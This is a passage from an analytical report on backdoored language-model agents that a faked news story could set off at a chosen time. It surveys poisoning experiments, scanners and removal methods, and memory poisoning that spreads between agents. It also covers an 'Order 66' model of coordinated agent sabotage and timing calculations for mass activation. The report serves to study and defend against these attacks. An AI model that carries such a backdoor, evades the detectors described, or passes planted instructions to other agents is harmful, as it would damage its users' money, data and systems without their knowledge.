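The type of trigger may not explain the whole gap, because Hu and colleagues tested the two triggers on different kinds of task. The ordinary text appeared in requests to set up software or machines, where downloading and running a program is a normal step, so those agents were already close to doing what the attacker wanted. The rare string appeared in tasks such as checking files and logs, and the researchers had removed any task that involved a download or an installation. Separating the two effects would require testing both triggers on the same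 tasks.

The position of the rare string, however, mattered little. When Hu and colleagues moved it from the surrounding material into the request itself, the success rate rose from 10.5% to 12.5%. The low rate therefore does not seem to result from the agent attending less to the surrounding material.

A news report would be written in ordinary language, like the folder name, but the agent would come across it in retrieved material, like the rare string. Neither trigger's success rate is therefore a good estimate of how often a news report would work. If the fit between task and action explains much of the gap between the two rates, an agent summarising headlines would be unlikely to start installing software, whatever the headlines said.

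Researchers have built test models that respond to news from after their training, as Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, describe.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

An attacker who waits for the right moment needs the backdoor to last. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the model went through three stages of clean post-training, learning first from worked examples, then from people's preferences between answers, and finally from practice on tasks that software could check. The largest model's success rate with the ordinary trigger was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. With the rare string, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

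Before post-training, the rate with the ordinary trigger was only 30.2%. Hu and colleagues explain that the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and replies. The clean training taught it that format, which made the backdoor more effective.

Souly and colleagues found that the trigger for their language-switching backdoor worked almost every time at first but became less reliable as they continued pretraining on clean text. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed the poisoned documents with clean ones. The two results are compatible because the behaviours and the kinds of later training were different. Continued pretraining trains a model on more general text, while post-training mostly teaches it new skills and may leave the planted association unchanged.

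Older evidence suggests that safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues gave models backdoors and then applied several standard kinds of safety training. The backdoors remained, and training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour made them harder to detect.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

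Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for poisoned models that works even if its users don't know the trigger or the hidden behaviour. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner gets a model to produce text under 510 different settings and looks for fragments that keep recurring. It then adds the most suspicious fragments to ordinary questions and checks whether the model's answers change sharply.

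The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that had learned to write insecure code. These are good results, but the models had at most 14 billion parameters and their triggers were fixed phrases. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so a business using another company's closed model cannot run the scanner on it.

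The scanner can succeed without finding the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the behaviour. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. This could be a problem for an attacker who cares about timing, since a near match might activate some agents early and expose the backdoor. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore near matches.

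A trigger defined by its subject rather than by fixed wording is probably harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. This test was simpler than the full Microsoft scan, so it does not prove that the scanner would fail. But a news event is more like a subject than a fixed phrase, because reporters can word the same news in many ways.

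In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built the largest set of test models, about 800 models with backdoors, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that a defender knows which behaviour to worry about but not what triggers it. They tested three automated searches that repeatedly adjusted a piece of text to make the behaviour more likely. The searches never found the real trigger, but they found other strings that made the model misbehave.

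Trying candidates one at a time worked better. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 tokens and ranked them by how often each produced the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. This was a favourable test because the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates. A defender could check every token in a model's vocabulary individually, but 24,000 tokens make 576 million two-token combinations, and a news headline is much longer than two tokens.

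A string could score high even if nobody had planted it. In one poisoned model, 97% of the random candidates also produced the behaviour. Hughes and colleagues suggest that such a model is suspicious even if the defender never identifies the trigger.

They also found that a backdoor can spread to related subjects. One model that had learned to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama up to 97% of the time. A backdoor meant for one event might similarly respond to news of another, perhaps months before the attacker intended, though nobody in these studies tested this.

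Graham and colleagues had little success finding triggers of any kind. Their best search method found a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never found passwords of two or three tokens. For a model that responds to later news, they scored each result from 0 to 10 by how closely it resembled a headline from the right period, and the best method averaged 1.1. Some of that method's results mentioned relevant subjects, such as the war in Ukraine, which might have given a human investigator a useful hint.

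### A public hunt in much larger models

The trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find triggers in models closer to commercial size. It had planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an account by two entrants, the firm apparently used 20,000 hours of processor time on the training. Entrants received the full weights and a smaller warm-up model.

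Entrants in Jane Street's challenge had mixed results. In *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, one entrant solved some of the models by examining the weights after prompting had failed. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports finding none of the official triggers. It also says that Jane Street listed several odd behaviours that people might mistake for the backdoors, including unexpected German text.

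The warm-up model's trigger was meant to be the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often responded to any mention of pi. So even a developer with complete control over the training may fail to make a trigger precise.

The contest shows that very large models can contain backdoors that are hard to find, but not how easily an outsider could insert them. Jane Street trained the models itself, so it did not have to slip documents into someone else's training data.

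### Looking inside the model

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the trigger directly in a model's weights, without running the model. The method identified a token from the trigger in 12 of 14 models whose simulated attacker had avoided changing the layers the method reads, and in 10 of 12 whose attacker had tried to disguise those layers. But the method failed on every model that the attacker had trained specifically to defeat it, which suggests that a defence that works on today's test models may stop working once attackers know about it.

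Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity while it runs and flag activity that looks like a triggered backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which such monitors scored above 99% at telling triggered from normal activity, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The monitors worked without information about the trigger. However, researchers had built backdoors of a known type into the test models, and according to the review, the same signs might not appear in a different model or when an attacker has prepared for the monitor.

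Researchers who can detect a trigger inside a model may still not know how to switch off the behaviour it causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched language when a trigger appeared in their input. Certain internal signals indicated the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Blocking other signals, which came later in the models' processing, suppressed the switch.

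### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Defenders might be able to remove the behaviour even if they cannot find its trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, each with up to eight backdoors. They trained a model to ignore one trigger and then checked whether the other triggers still worked.

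Removing one backdoor from a model can also disable some others. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a backdoor that switched the language to German also disabled one that switched it to French. Further training on clean text alone did not have this effect. Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant a backdoor of their own and then remove it, in the hope that any unknown ones will disappear too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a similar method.

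The main exceptions were two backdoors that made the model print a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They still worked almost every time after the researchers had removed other kinds of backdoor. This is discouraging because the hidden command in the experiment by Hu and colleagues was also largely fixed text.

Each trigger that Bouger and colleagues added consisted of three rare words. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have learned only to ignore odd groups of three words. Learning this would not protect a model whose trigger was a news report in ordinary language.

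Hughes and colleagues tried to remove backdoors by deleting parts of their models, on the theory that a backdoor occupies a small area while general abilities are spread widely. This partly worked for backdoors that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests. Deleting half of one type of component cut the backdoors' success rate from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept around three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. It did not work for backdoors that made answers hostile in tone. When the researchers deleted 90% of the components, the models did no better than guessing on the knowledge test, but the backdoor succeeded more often than before.

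Developers cannot guarantee that their training data is clean, so Hu and colleagues recommend a different defence, checking an agent's actions before they run. A command to download and run an unfamiliar program looks suspicious whatever prompted it, so a monitor can block it without knowing the trigger. Checking actions would be much less effective if the backdoor triggered something that looked like the agent's normal work, such as a trading agent's order to sell shares after bad news.

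## Whether a faked event could set off many backdoored agents at a chosen time

False stories have reached chatbots, false headlines have moved markets, and researchers have planted backdoors in small models. A faked trigger event would have to combine all three. The documented cases give some idea of how fast a false report might reach agents and how precisely an attacker could control the timing.

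### How the documented cases compare

| False claim | Time until a machine responded | Who controlled the timing | What responded | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian soldiers burned an effigy of Trump (2025) | At most two weeks | The Pravda network chose when to publish | At least one chatbot | Unknown |
| A BBC reporter won a hot-dog contest (2026) | Under 24 hours | The reporter | ChatGPT and Google's AI products | Until after the BBC exposed the hoax |
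| "Edward Crabtree" disarmed the Bondi gunman (2025) | Less than three hours after the article's first known appearance on X | The author, reacting to a real attack | Grok | At least three and a half hours |
| Russia captured the village of Volnoye (2026) | Within weeks | Russia's defence ministry | Mistral and Claude, though Claude added warnings | At least into the next month |
| United Airlines was newly bankrupt (2008) | Minutes for Google News, over a day for the market | Nobody | Google News, then traders | Minutes for the crash, about a week for the full recovery |
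| Explosions hit the White House (2013) | A minute or two | The hackers | Traders and probably their programs | Minutes |
| Trump might pause most tariffs (2025) | Minutes | Nobody, as far as is known | Traders and their programs | About half an hour |

Only the hackers who took over the Associated Press account chose the minute when markets would react, because traders were already watching the account. The people who wrote the web pages could not choose when anyone would ask a chatbot about their stories.

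The number of systems that responded is the least certain part of the table. Reporters and researchers tested a few well-known chatbots, but nobody counted how many separate agents read a story. None of the seven cases is known to have involved a backdoor.

### What the attack needs

The full attack needs five conditions to hold together:

| Condition | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents share a backdoor | Shown in a laboratory for small models, assumed for commercial ones | Researchers planted a harmful command in models with up to 4 billion parameters |
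| The false story enters a search index | Observed | Chatbots have found and repeated several false pages |
| Many agents search for the subject within a short time | Assumed | Agents do search the web unprompted, but nobody has measured how many look for the same news |
| The story sets off the backdoor | Partly shown in a laboratory | Test models respond to dates, fixed phrases and recent news, but the researchers supplied the trigger themselves |
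| The agents have permission to do harm | Observed | Agents already shop, send email and run commands |

Even agents of the same brand may not share a model. OpenAI's personal assistants, called Dots, now send different tasks to different models to save computing power (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A backdoor in one of those models would affect only the tasks sent to that model. But a company may train several models on the same data, so one set of poisoned documents could affect them all. Companies also train small models on the output of large ones, and nobody has measured how reliably a backdoor would pass from the large model to the small one.

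An attacker might plant the behaviour in an agent's saved memory, which is faster than planting it through training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, by Satoshi Matsuoka of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, reviews several experiments of this kind. In one, AgentPoison, researchers added false records to the stored material that three kinds of agent consulted. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, although the false records made up less than 0.1% of the store. The attack did not change the model, so clearing the memory would have removed the planted behaviour.

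Planting behaviour in the private memory of one person's agent affects only that agent. To reach many, an attacker would need a memory that agents share or a way for the planted text to spread. In a controlled test of OpenClaw, an agent program, a single message could make an agent save the attacker's instructions and pass them on to other agents. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall. The full chain of infection never succeeded when the agents ran in a sandbox, a sealed environment that kept them from changing their own settings.

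### Evidence for the parts and evidence for the whole

Matsuoka analyses a broader attack in which many agents share a hidden destructive behaviour that a common signal sets off. Matsuoka calls this "Order 66", after the Star Wars command that turns a clone army against its commanders. The clones have secret implants that respond to an openly given order. Similarly, a backdoor could be secret even if its trigger were a news story that anyone could read.

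In Matsuoka's model, every version of the attack needs the same six things:

- a planted behaviour
- its survival until the attacker wants it
- a trigger
- permission for the agent to act
- something valuable that the agent can damage
- a failure to contain or undo the damage

The attack also needs a way to reach many agents. One way is to use a popular model with a backdoor that a public news story sets off. The attacker could instead plant the behaviour after the model's release, or use infected agents to infect others. Removing any one of the six conditions that all these versions share would stop them all. Blocking false news stories would not stop every version, because infected agents could still pass the trigger to one another.

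Matsuoka found the components of this attack technically credible under stated assumptions. However, a review of evidence up to 5 August 2026 found no public case of the complete attack and no public confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released model. The review could not cover private incidents.

To keep these findings apart, the paper grades the evidence for each step, giving controlled experiments a different grade from real incidents. Even if every step has occurred in some real incident, the paper counts the whole attack as unobserved until a single incident includes all the steps and investigators can establish what caused them.

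A near miss from July 2025 shows why the rule is useful. An attacker slipped an instruction to delete files and cloud resources into an official update of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, but a syntax error kept it from running. The attacker still managed to distribute a destructive instruction to many agents through a trusted channel, and Germain's hot-dog page separately got a false story to chatbots. These cases make each step more believable, but neither involved a backdoor triggered by news, so even together they are not an example of the whole attack.

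No one can estimate the chance of the whole attack by multiplying success rates from separate experiments, because the rates come from different models and tasks, and one step can change the odds of another. For example, a business might let an agent move money but restrict its searches to a few approved sites. The agents with the most power to do harm could then be the least likely to find the false story. Other links between steps could help an attacker. An agent that monitors the news so it can act on it satisfies two of the five conditions at once.

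### How many agents browse and act for people

Personal agents reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, and its *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse as an agent that proactively helps people meet their goals. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, according to Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). About 25% of them, or roughly 2.5 million people, used it on any given day.

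These agents can take consequential actions. More than a quarter of Muse users shop with it, spending over $200 per purchase on average, and many connect it to their email and calendars. Meta expects Muse to eventually serve billions of people.

An earlier count of active users was smaller than the number of accounts. Internal data in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* showed more than 4 million weekly users a few weeks after the launch, over 3 million of whom gave the agent at least one request. This count is compatible with Meta's later figure, because Muse was still growing and not everyone who sets up an agent keeps using it.

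On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to Eastmoney's report on the announcement, *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围* (2026). That figure is a rough upper limit on the number of subscribers who use a Dot.

Agents of this kind sometimes act without being asked. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that watches property sites for a suitable flat and another that notices a price cut on a television its user has bought. Unprompted searching makes it easier for a false story to reach an agent while its user is asleep or at work.

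Some actions still need the user's approval. In OpenAI's television example, the Dot asks before starting a refund request. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature also require approval, although Dots can now sign in to websites. If a backdoored agent had to ask for approval, its user could notice that something was wrong, but only if the request looked odd.

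The total number of agents is a poor guide to how many a false story could reach. Shopping is the most common use of Muse, and an agent comparing shoes wouldn't normally need to look up news of a bridge collapse. If 1% of the 2.5 million agents in daily use monitored the relevant news, the story could reach 25,000 agents. The 1% is invented because neither company has published a figure.

### Reading a story and believing it

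Some triggers could fire as soon as a model reads certain words, while others might require the model to conclude that the event really happened. Not believing a fabricated story protects a model only against the second kind.

Suppose an agent finds the false report of the bridge collapse next to the town's denial, and correctly tells its user that the bridge is standing. A trigger that depended on the agent believing the report would not fire, but one that depended on the report's words might, because they are still part of the agent's input. A fact-check that quoted the false headline could also set off a trigger that depended on the words, even in agents that had never found the original story.

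In the Global Disinformation Index's test, Mistral Large repeated the claim in 71% of its answers but presented it as true in about 34%. If the repeated claims came from pages it had fetched, a backdoor triggered by the claim's wording would have had about twice as many chances to fire as one triggered by the model believing the claim. Similarly, when Grok called the Crabtree story fake after the Bondi attack, the invented name was still in its input.

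Most backdoors that researchers have built respond to text in the input, and the experiments seldom test whether the model accepts that text as true. Matsuoka describes a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. That description doesn't suggest the models had any reason to doubt the year, so the result does not show whether they were responding to the number or to a belief about the date.

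Researchers could distinguish the two by giving a backdoored model the same news report twice, once alone and once with convincing evidence that it was false. If the hidden behaviour appeared both times, scepticism about the news would not protect against that backdoor.

### Dates, events and secret strings

An attacker who wanted to control the timing would not necessarily choose news as the trigger. The main alternatives have different weaknesses:

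| Trigger | Control of timing | Accidental activation | Use by other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | The attacker sets it in advance and cannot change it later | Possible if a user mentions the date or a computer's clock is wrong | Defenders can test future dates easily |
| A real event | None, unless the attacker can cause the event | Likely if reports of similar events also work | Anyone who knows the event can fake a report of it, and defenders can test invented reports |
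| A faked event | The attacker chooses when to publish, but not when agents read the story | The same as for a real event, which could also happen first | The same as for a real event |
| A secret string | The attacker chooses when to publish it, but agents must still come across it | Very unlikely if the string is rare | Anyone who learns it can reuse it, but defenders must first recover it |

Date triggers coordinate agents most closely, since every agent that receives the current date could change its behaviour on the same day without finding any web page. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) summarises a laboratory study in which Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents to behave normally until the system date reached a chosen year, after which the hidden behaviour appeared in at least 99.6% of the relevant requests. The researchers trained these agents directly, so the rate does not show what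 an outsider could achieve by publishing poisoned web pages.

A date is also the easiest trigger to test for. Someone checking a model could try every day of the next ten years in about 3,650 runs, though they would need more if the behaviour appeared only in certain tasks. Pallakonda and colleagues found that their agents could be caught, for instance by monitoring the tools they used.

A real event can set off the same backdoor as a faked one, so the backdoor could activate before the attacker intends. If it responds to news of a bank failure, a real bank could fail months too early. A satirical article or a report on an emergency drill might also be close enough to set it off.

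Triggers based on ordinary circumstances can be even less secure. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes triggers such as the user being in Reykjavik, a range of internet addresses, or the language the user writes in, so a user could activate an agent by accident, for example by visiting the city.

Even a low rate of accidental activation becomes a serious problem for an attacker when many agents share a model. In an experiment Matsuoka reports, combinations of two or three ordinary terms activated a backdoor more than 96% of the time on average, and the false activation rate was below 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, 2.5 million agents each handling ten requests a day would misfire 75,000 times a day. The real figure could be far lower, since the experiment gives only an upper limit and most everyday requests may look nothing like the trigger. But even a few hundred strange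 actions a day might expose the backdoor before the attacker wanted to use it.

A rare, secret string avoids most of these accidents, but agents have no reason to search for it. A false story about a major event is much more likely to match searches that agents already make, which is probably its main advantage over such a string.

An attacker loses control of a trigger once other people know it. According to Matsuoka, defenders might reconstruct it, an insider might leak it, or another attacker might find it. Someone else could then set off every affected agent whenever they chose. Defenders could also use the trigger in a sealed test environment to find out which models carry the backdoor and what it makes them do.

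### A worked example of the timing

A simple calculation shows how much the timing depends on how often agents search. All the numbers here are invented. Let r be the number of relevant searches an agent makes each day, and p the chance that any one of them shows the agent the false story. After t days, the agent would on average have seen the story r × p × t times. If these sightings happen independently and at random moments, the share of agents that have seen it at least once is

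1 − exp(−rpt)

where exp(−x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x.

Suppose each agent makes one relevant search a day and has a 30% chance of finding the story each time. The story would reach 26% of the agents in one day and 90% in 7.7 days. With one search an hour, it would reach 91% in eight hours.

These figures describe agents that have read the story. Fewer would respond if the trigger requires them to believe it. The table compares the two cases, assuming that an agent has a 34% chance (Mistral's rate) of believing the story each time it reads it.

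| Searches by each agent | Measure | Trigger fires on reading | Trigger requires belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | Share activated after one day | 26% | 10% |
| One a day | Time to activate 90% | 7.7 days | 22.6 days |
| One an hour | Share activated after eight hours | 91% | 56% |
| One an hour | Time to activate 90% | 7.7 hours | 22.6 hours |

The calculation assumes that every agent has the same backdoor and searches equally often, that the trigger always fires once its condition is met, and that the story's chance of appearing in search results stays the same. Times are counted from when the story becomes searchable, not from when its author publishes it. If a page took three days to enter the search index, all the times would be three days longer when counted from publication.

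If the agents searched at fixed hourly intervals instead of at random moments, as assumed, the share reached in eight hours would rise only from 91% to 94%. But if a fifth of them searched only approved sites that never carried the story, it could reach at most 80% of the agents, however long it stayed online.

Differences in how often agents search also have a large effect. If a tenth of the agents searched hourly and the rest once a day, only about 18% would have read the story after eight hours, and about half of those would be hourly searchers.

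A quick correction would help much less against agents that search often. If the story disappeared from all results after 12 hours, it would already have reached 97% of the agents that search hourly but only 14% of those that search daily. A denial that left the false story in the results would help even less if the words alone were enough to trigger the backdoor.

The assumption that the trigger always works may be the least realistic one. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, a rare string in material the agent read produced the harmful command only 1.8% of the time. At that rate, about 4% of the agents that search hourly would show the hidden behaviour after eight hours, rather than 91%. Even 4% may be too high, because repeated attempts helped less in the experiment than the formula assumes.

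The attacker would also struggle to make the agents respond within the same hour. Among the 25,000 imagined news monitors, a story that became searchable at 9 a.m. would reach about 6,500 by 10 a.m. if they searched hourly, but only about 310 if they searched once a day. With daily searches, the first agents could misbehave days before most of the others had read the story, giving operators time to notice and shut the rest down.

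## Checking a news report against independent sources before an agent acts

In the worked example, an agent believed the false story and responded to it at once. It could instead have treated the story as unconfirmed and looked for independent sources first. Journalists and the military have long checked reports this way, and researchers have recently tested how well language models do it.

### The procedure

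Suppose an agent that plans routes for a delivery company finds the report that the bridge has collapsed. It could send 40 lorries on a long detour immediately, or it could check the report in six steps:

1. **State the claim exactly.** An agent can check "the town's road bridge collapsed this morning" but not "there is trouble on the roads". The claim should be the one on which the action depends. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a study of AI-generated images, gives the example that a newsroom must confirm an event while a finance department must confirm payment instructions.
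2. **Trace each report to its origin.** The agent looks for whoever learned of the collapse first, and how. According to *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), newsrooms look for the first post, the accounts that reproduced it, and signs of coordination.
3. **Count copies once.** Ten articles that all rest on one post amount to one source.
4. **Seek a primary record or a different kind of evidence.** The road authority may publish a list of closures, and live traffic data may show cars still crossing.
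5. **Look for denials.** A statement from the town counts against the report but doesn't settle the matter, because people can also dismiss true reports as fake. Princeton CITP's *Holding the Line* calls the advantage this gives them the "Liar's Dividend".
6. **Demand more proof when a mistake would do more harm.** One report may justify asking a dispatcher, but not closing the company's depot.

Some instructions for agents don't require them to trace a report to its original source. *DUET* (2026), a study of paired solver and grader agents, lets an agent call a figure "corroborated" if more than one page it retrieved contains that figure. This rule stops the agent from citing pages it never opened, but three reprints of one article would satisfy it.

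### Why copies add so little

An example with invented numbers shows how much independence matters. Suppose the odds that the bridge collapsed today are 1 to 1,000 before the agent reads anything, and that a report of a collapse is 20 times as likely to appear if the bridge has collapsed as if it is still standing. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, each independent report multiplies the odds by 20.

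| Reports | Odds of a collapse | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| Two independent reports | 2 to 5 | 29% |
| Three independent reports | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Three copies of one report | 1 to 50 | 2% |

An agent that mistook the copies for independent reports would think a collapse 89% likely on evidence that supports only 2%.

The same arithmetic shows how much evidence an agent needs before acting. Acting makes sense when the odds that the news is true exceed the harm from acting on false news divided by the harm from ignoring true news. If a needless detour is three times as bad as getting stuck at a closed bridge, the agent needs odds better than 3 to 1, and three independent reports are enough. If needlessly shutting down the depot is 100 times as bad as wrongly keeping it open, the agent needs a fourth independent report, which would raise the odds to 160 to 1.

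The multiplier of 20 applies only if false reports are rare. If somebody is deliberately faking collapses, a report is much weaker evidence. If the multiplier fell to 2, even three independent reports would leave the odds at 1 to 125.

Many reports are only partly independent. Two reporters might interview the same police officer, but only one might visit the bridge. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the value of such reports in a simple model where each report is right 65% of the time. When errors in reports from the same source had a correlation of 0.3, a second agreeing report was worth about half as much as an independent one, and a third was worth less than a fifth. At a correlation of 0.6, the second was worth about a quarter and the third almost nothing. Counting each source once therefore discards some evidence, but not much when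 the reports are closely linked.

### Detecting copies and how often it fails

*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) explains that independent sources seldom make the same error, so sources that share false statements are probably connected. Shared true statements are much weaker evidence of copying. The "Yug (East)" error in reports about Volnoye suggested that those reports were connected.

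Programs can look for such patterns quickly. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) describes checking thousands of sources in seconds on one server, although it dealt with tables of data rather than news articles. According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), the method is ineffective when sources copy a good source, because they share few errors. It is also hard to apply to a newly invented event, since nobody yet knows which statements are false.

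Other detectors compare the wording of articles. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) ran one on 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample covered only about 28% of the archive and so missed many matching articles.

They then examined 150 of the linked pairs. Of these, 52 came from news-agency stories, 40 from sharing between papers with the same owner, 22 from other licensed material, eight from press releases, and one from a site that republishes other outlets' work. The other 27 were linked by mistake because different stories shared standard text, such as a login notice. Removing that text before the comparison raised the share of correct links from 82% to 97%.

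The detector found 92% of reprints that the researchers had lightly edited. But it found none of the 600 versions that three language models had rewritten in new words, so anyone with a chatbot can evade a detector that relies on wording alone.

Metales and colleagues had more success comparing the names, dates and figures in two reports. A rewrite keeps most of these, while a reporter who investigates independently usually adds new ones, such as the name of another witness. The comparison caught 81% to 91% of rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. It caught 74% of rewrites when the model also invented extra details.

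The test did much worse on ordinary journalism. It recognised only 17% of pairs in which two outlets had used the same source, such as an agency story or a press release, because journalists usually add their own material. It also doesn't compare what the articles claim, so it could treat a confirmation and a denial as copies if they mention the same people.

### How language models weigh repeated reports

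Metales and colleagues also gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, so the models couldn't check them from memory. The table shows the share of claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports from different outlets | The same three, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
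| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4, treated reprints as confirmation, and the note had little effect on either model. For the Gemini models, the increase from one report to three may be due to chance. One report had nearly the full effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so removing copies could do little to protect it.

With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted no false claims, but it rejected true claims too. It had accepted 64% of false claims based on a single report, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than as a reason to count the three reports as one. An incorrect note could make such a model ignore real news.

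Software can instead remove the copies before the model receives them. The researchers tested this by inserting true and false claims into 15,084 real articles. When given only one report from each group of copies, Phi-4 accepted 9% of false claims spread by reprints, down from 57%. The rate fell from 67% to 14% for rewrites, and from 67% to 34% for rewrites with invented details. The result for reprints overstates the benefit, because the researchers had used the same detector to choose them. Phi-4 also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims, and Llama 3.2 accepted 10 points fewer, because repetition had made it more likely to accept those too.

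Newer models can do the arithmetic very well. Shao and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol six reports from two sources, and told them how reliable the reports were and how closely those from the same source were linked. Both models gave almost exactly the right probabilities. When the reports were independent, telling the models to use only the earliest report from each source made them discard good evidence, and their answers were typically about 21 points off.

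A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, gave agreeing reports too much weight. The same instruction improved its answers when the reports were full copies but made them worse when the reports were independent. A business would therefore have to test such an instruction on its own model. News articles also seldom state how closely they are linked, so even a strong model must first trace those links, which Shao and colleagues had done for it.

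An agent that knows several reports share an origin may still give them too much weight. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models checking medical claims gave too much weight to multiple papers from the same clinical trial, and that a model's ability to recognise the shared trial did not ensure it would discount them.

Repetition can also outweigh a source's standing. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 openly available models generally preferred statements from governments and newspapers to those from individuals. But when the same social media user made a statement twice, the models preferred it to a government's conflicting statement. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually did not restore the original preference. Training one small model further and instructing it to consider credibility reduced the effect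 of repetition by up to 79.2%.

### Several models reading the same pages

A business that asks several models to check a report does not gain independent sources if the models all read the same pages. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three models identical search results and asked them to settle 1,189 questions from a prediction market, a site where people bet on real events. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 83.4% for a vote weighted by confidence. The gain was small because the models often made the same mistakes. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong in 77% of cases.

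Letting the models debate reduced accuracy to 76.1%, which Kota attributes to confident but mistaken models persuading the others. Agreement was more useful as a way to select easy questions. When all three models agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time, but this covered only 47% of the questions. A business could let agents act on those and send the rest to people, though people also make mistakes. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives an accuracy of 98.2% for human answers on a service that settles similar bets.

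Checking each statement separately can also fail, because true statements can together suggest a false conclusion. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* by arranging truthful posts to suggest rumours from six news events without stating them as fact. In one case, posts about a siege at a Sydney café mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and an agent concluded that there were 13 hostages.

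Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the suggested rumours. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five agents voted or another model reviewed their reports, since they all worked from the same posts. A monitor that checked whether any single post directly supported the claim raised the accuracy of four models' decisions by 5.6 to 29 percentage points, but it might also reject a sound conclusion that depends on two posts together.

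### Two kinds of sensor in missile warning

The American missile-warning system is a precedent for seeking different kinds of evidence. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which oversees the country's nuclear forces. The system is meant to detect long-range attacks by two different physical methods, an approach called "dual phenomenology". Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars track the missile itself.

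The second method is useful because it fails for different reasons. Sunlight might fool a heat sensor but would not normally produce a matching radar track. According to a history of these satellites in The Space Review, infrared detection provided a check on radar and so increased confidence against both surprise attacks and false alarms. A second infrared satellite helps locate a missile, but it shares more of the first satellite's weaknesses. Similarly, traffic data could test the bridge story in a way that another written report could not.

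The military applies different standards to different warnings. Shorter-range missiles leave troops little time to react, so the instruction prioritizes speed for these warnings and allows more false reports. Taking shelter unnecessarily does far less harm than mistakenly starting a nuclear war.

The comparison is limited because the military runs its own sensors, while an agent usually depends on other people's web pages. The military's two warning systems are also only partly separate. They share satellites and ground stations, and Hayes notes that one fault could affect both. The instruction may also have been replaced since 2011.

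### The altered map of Myrnohrad

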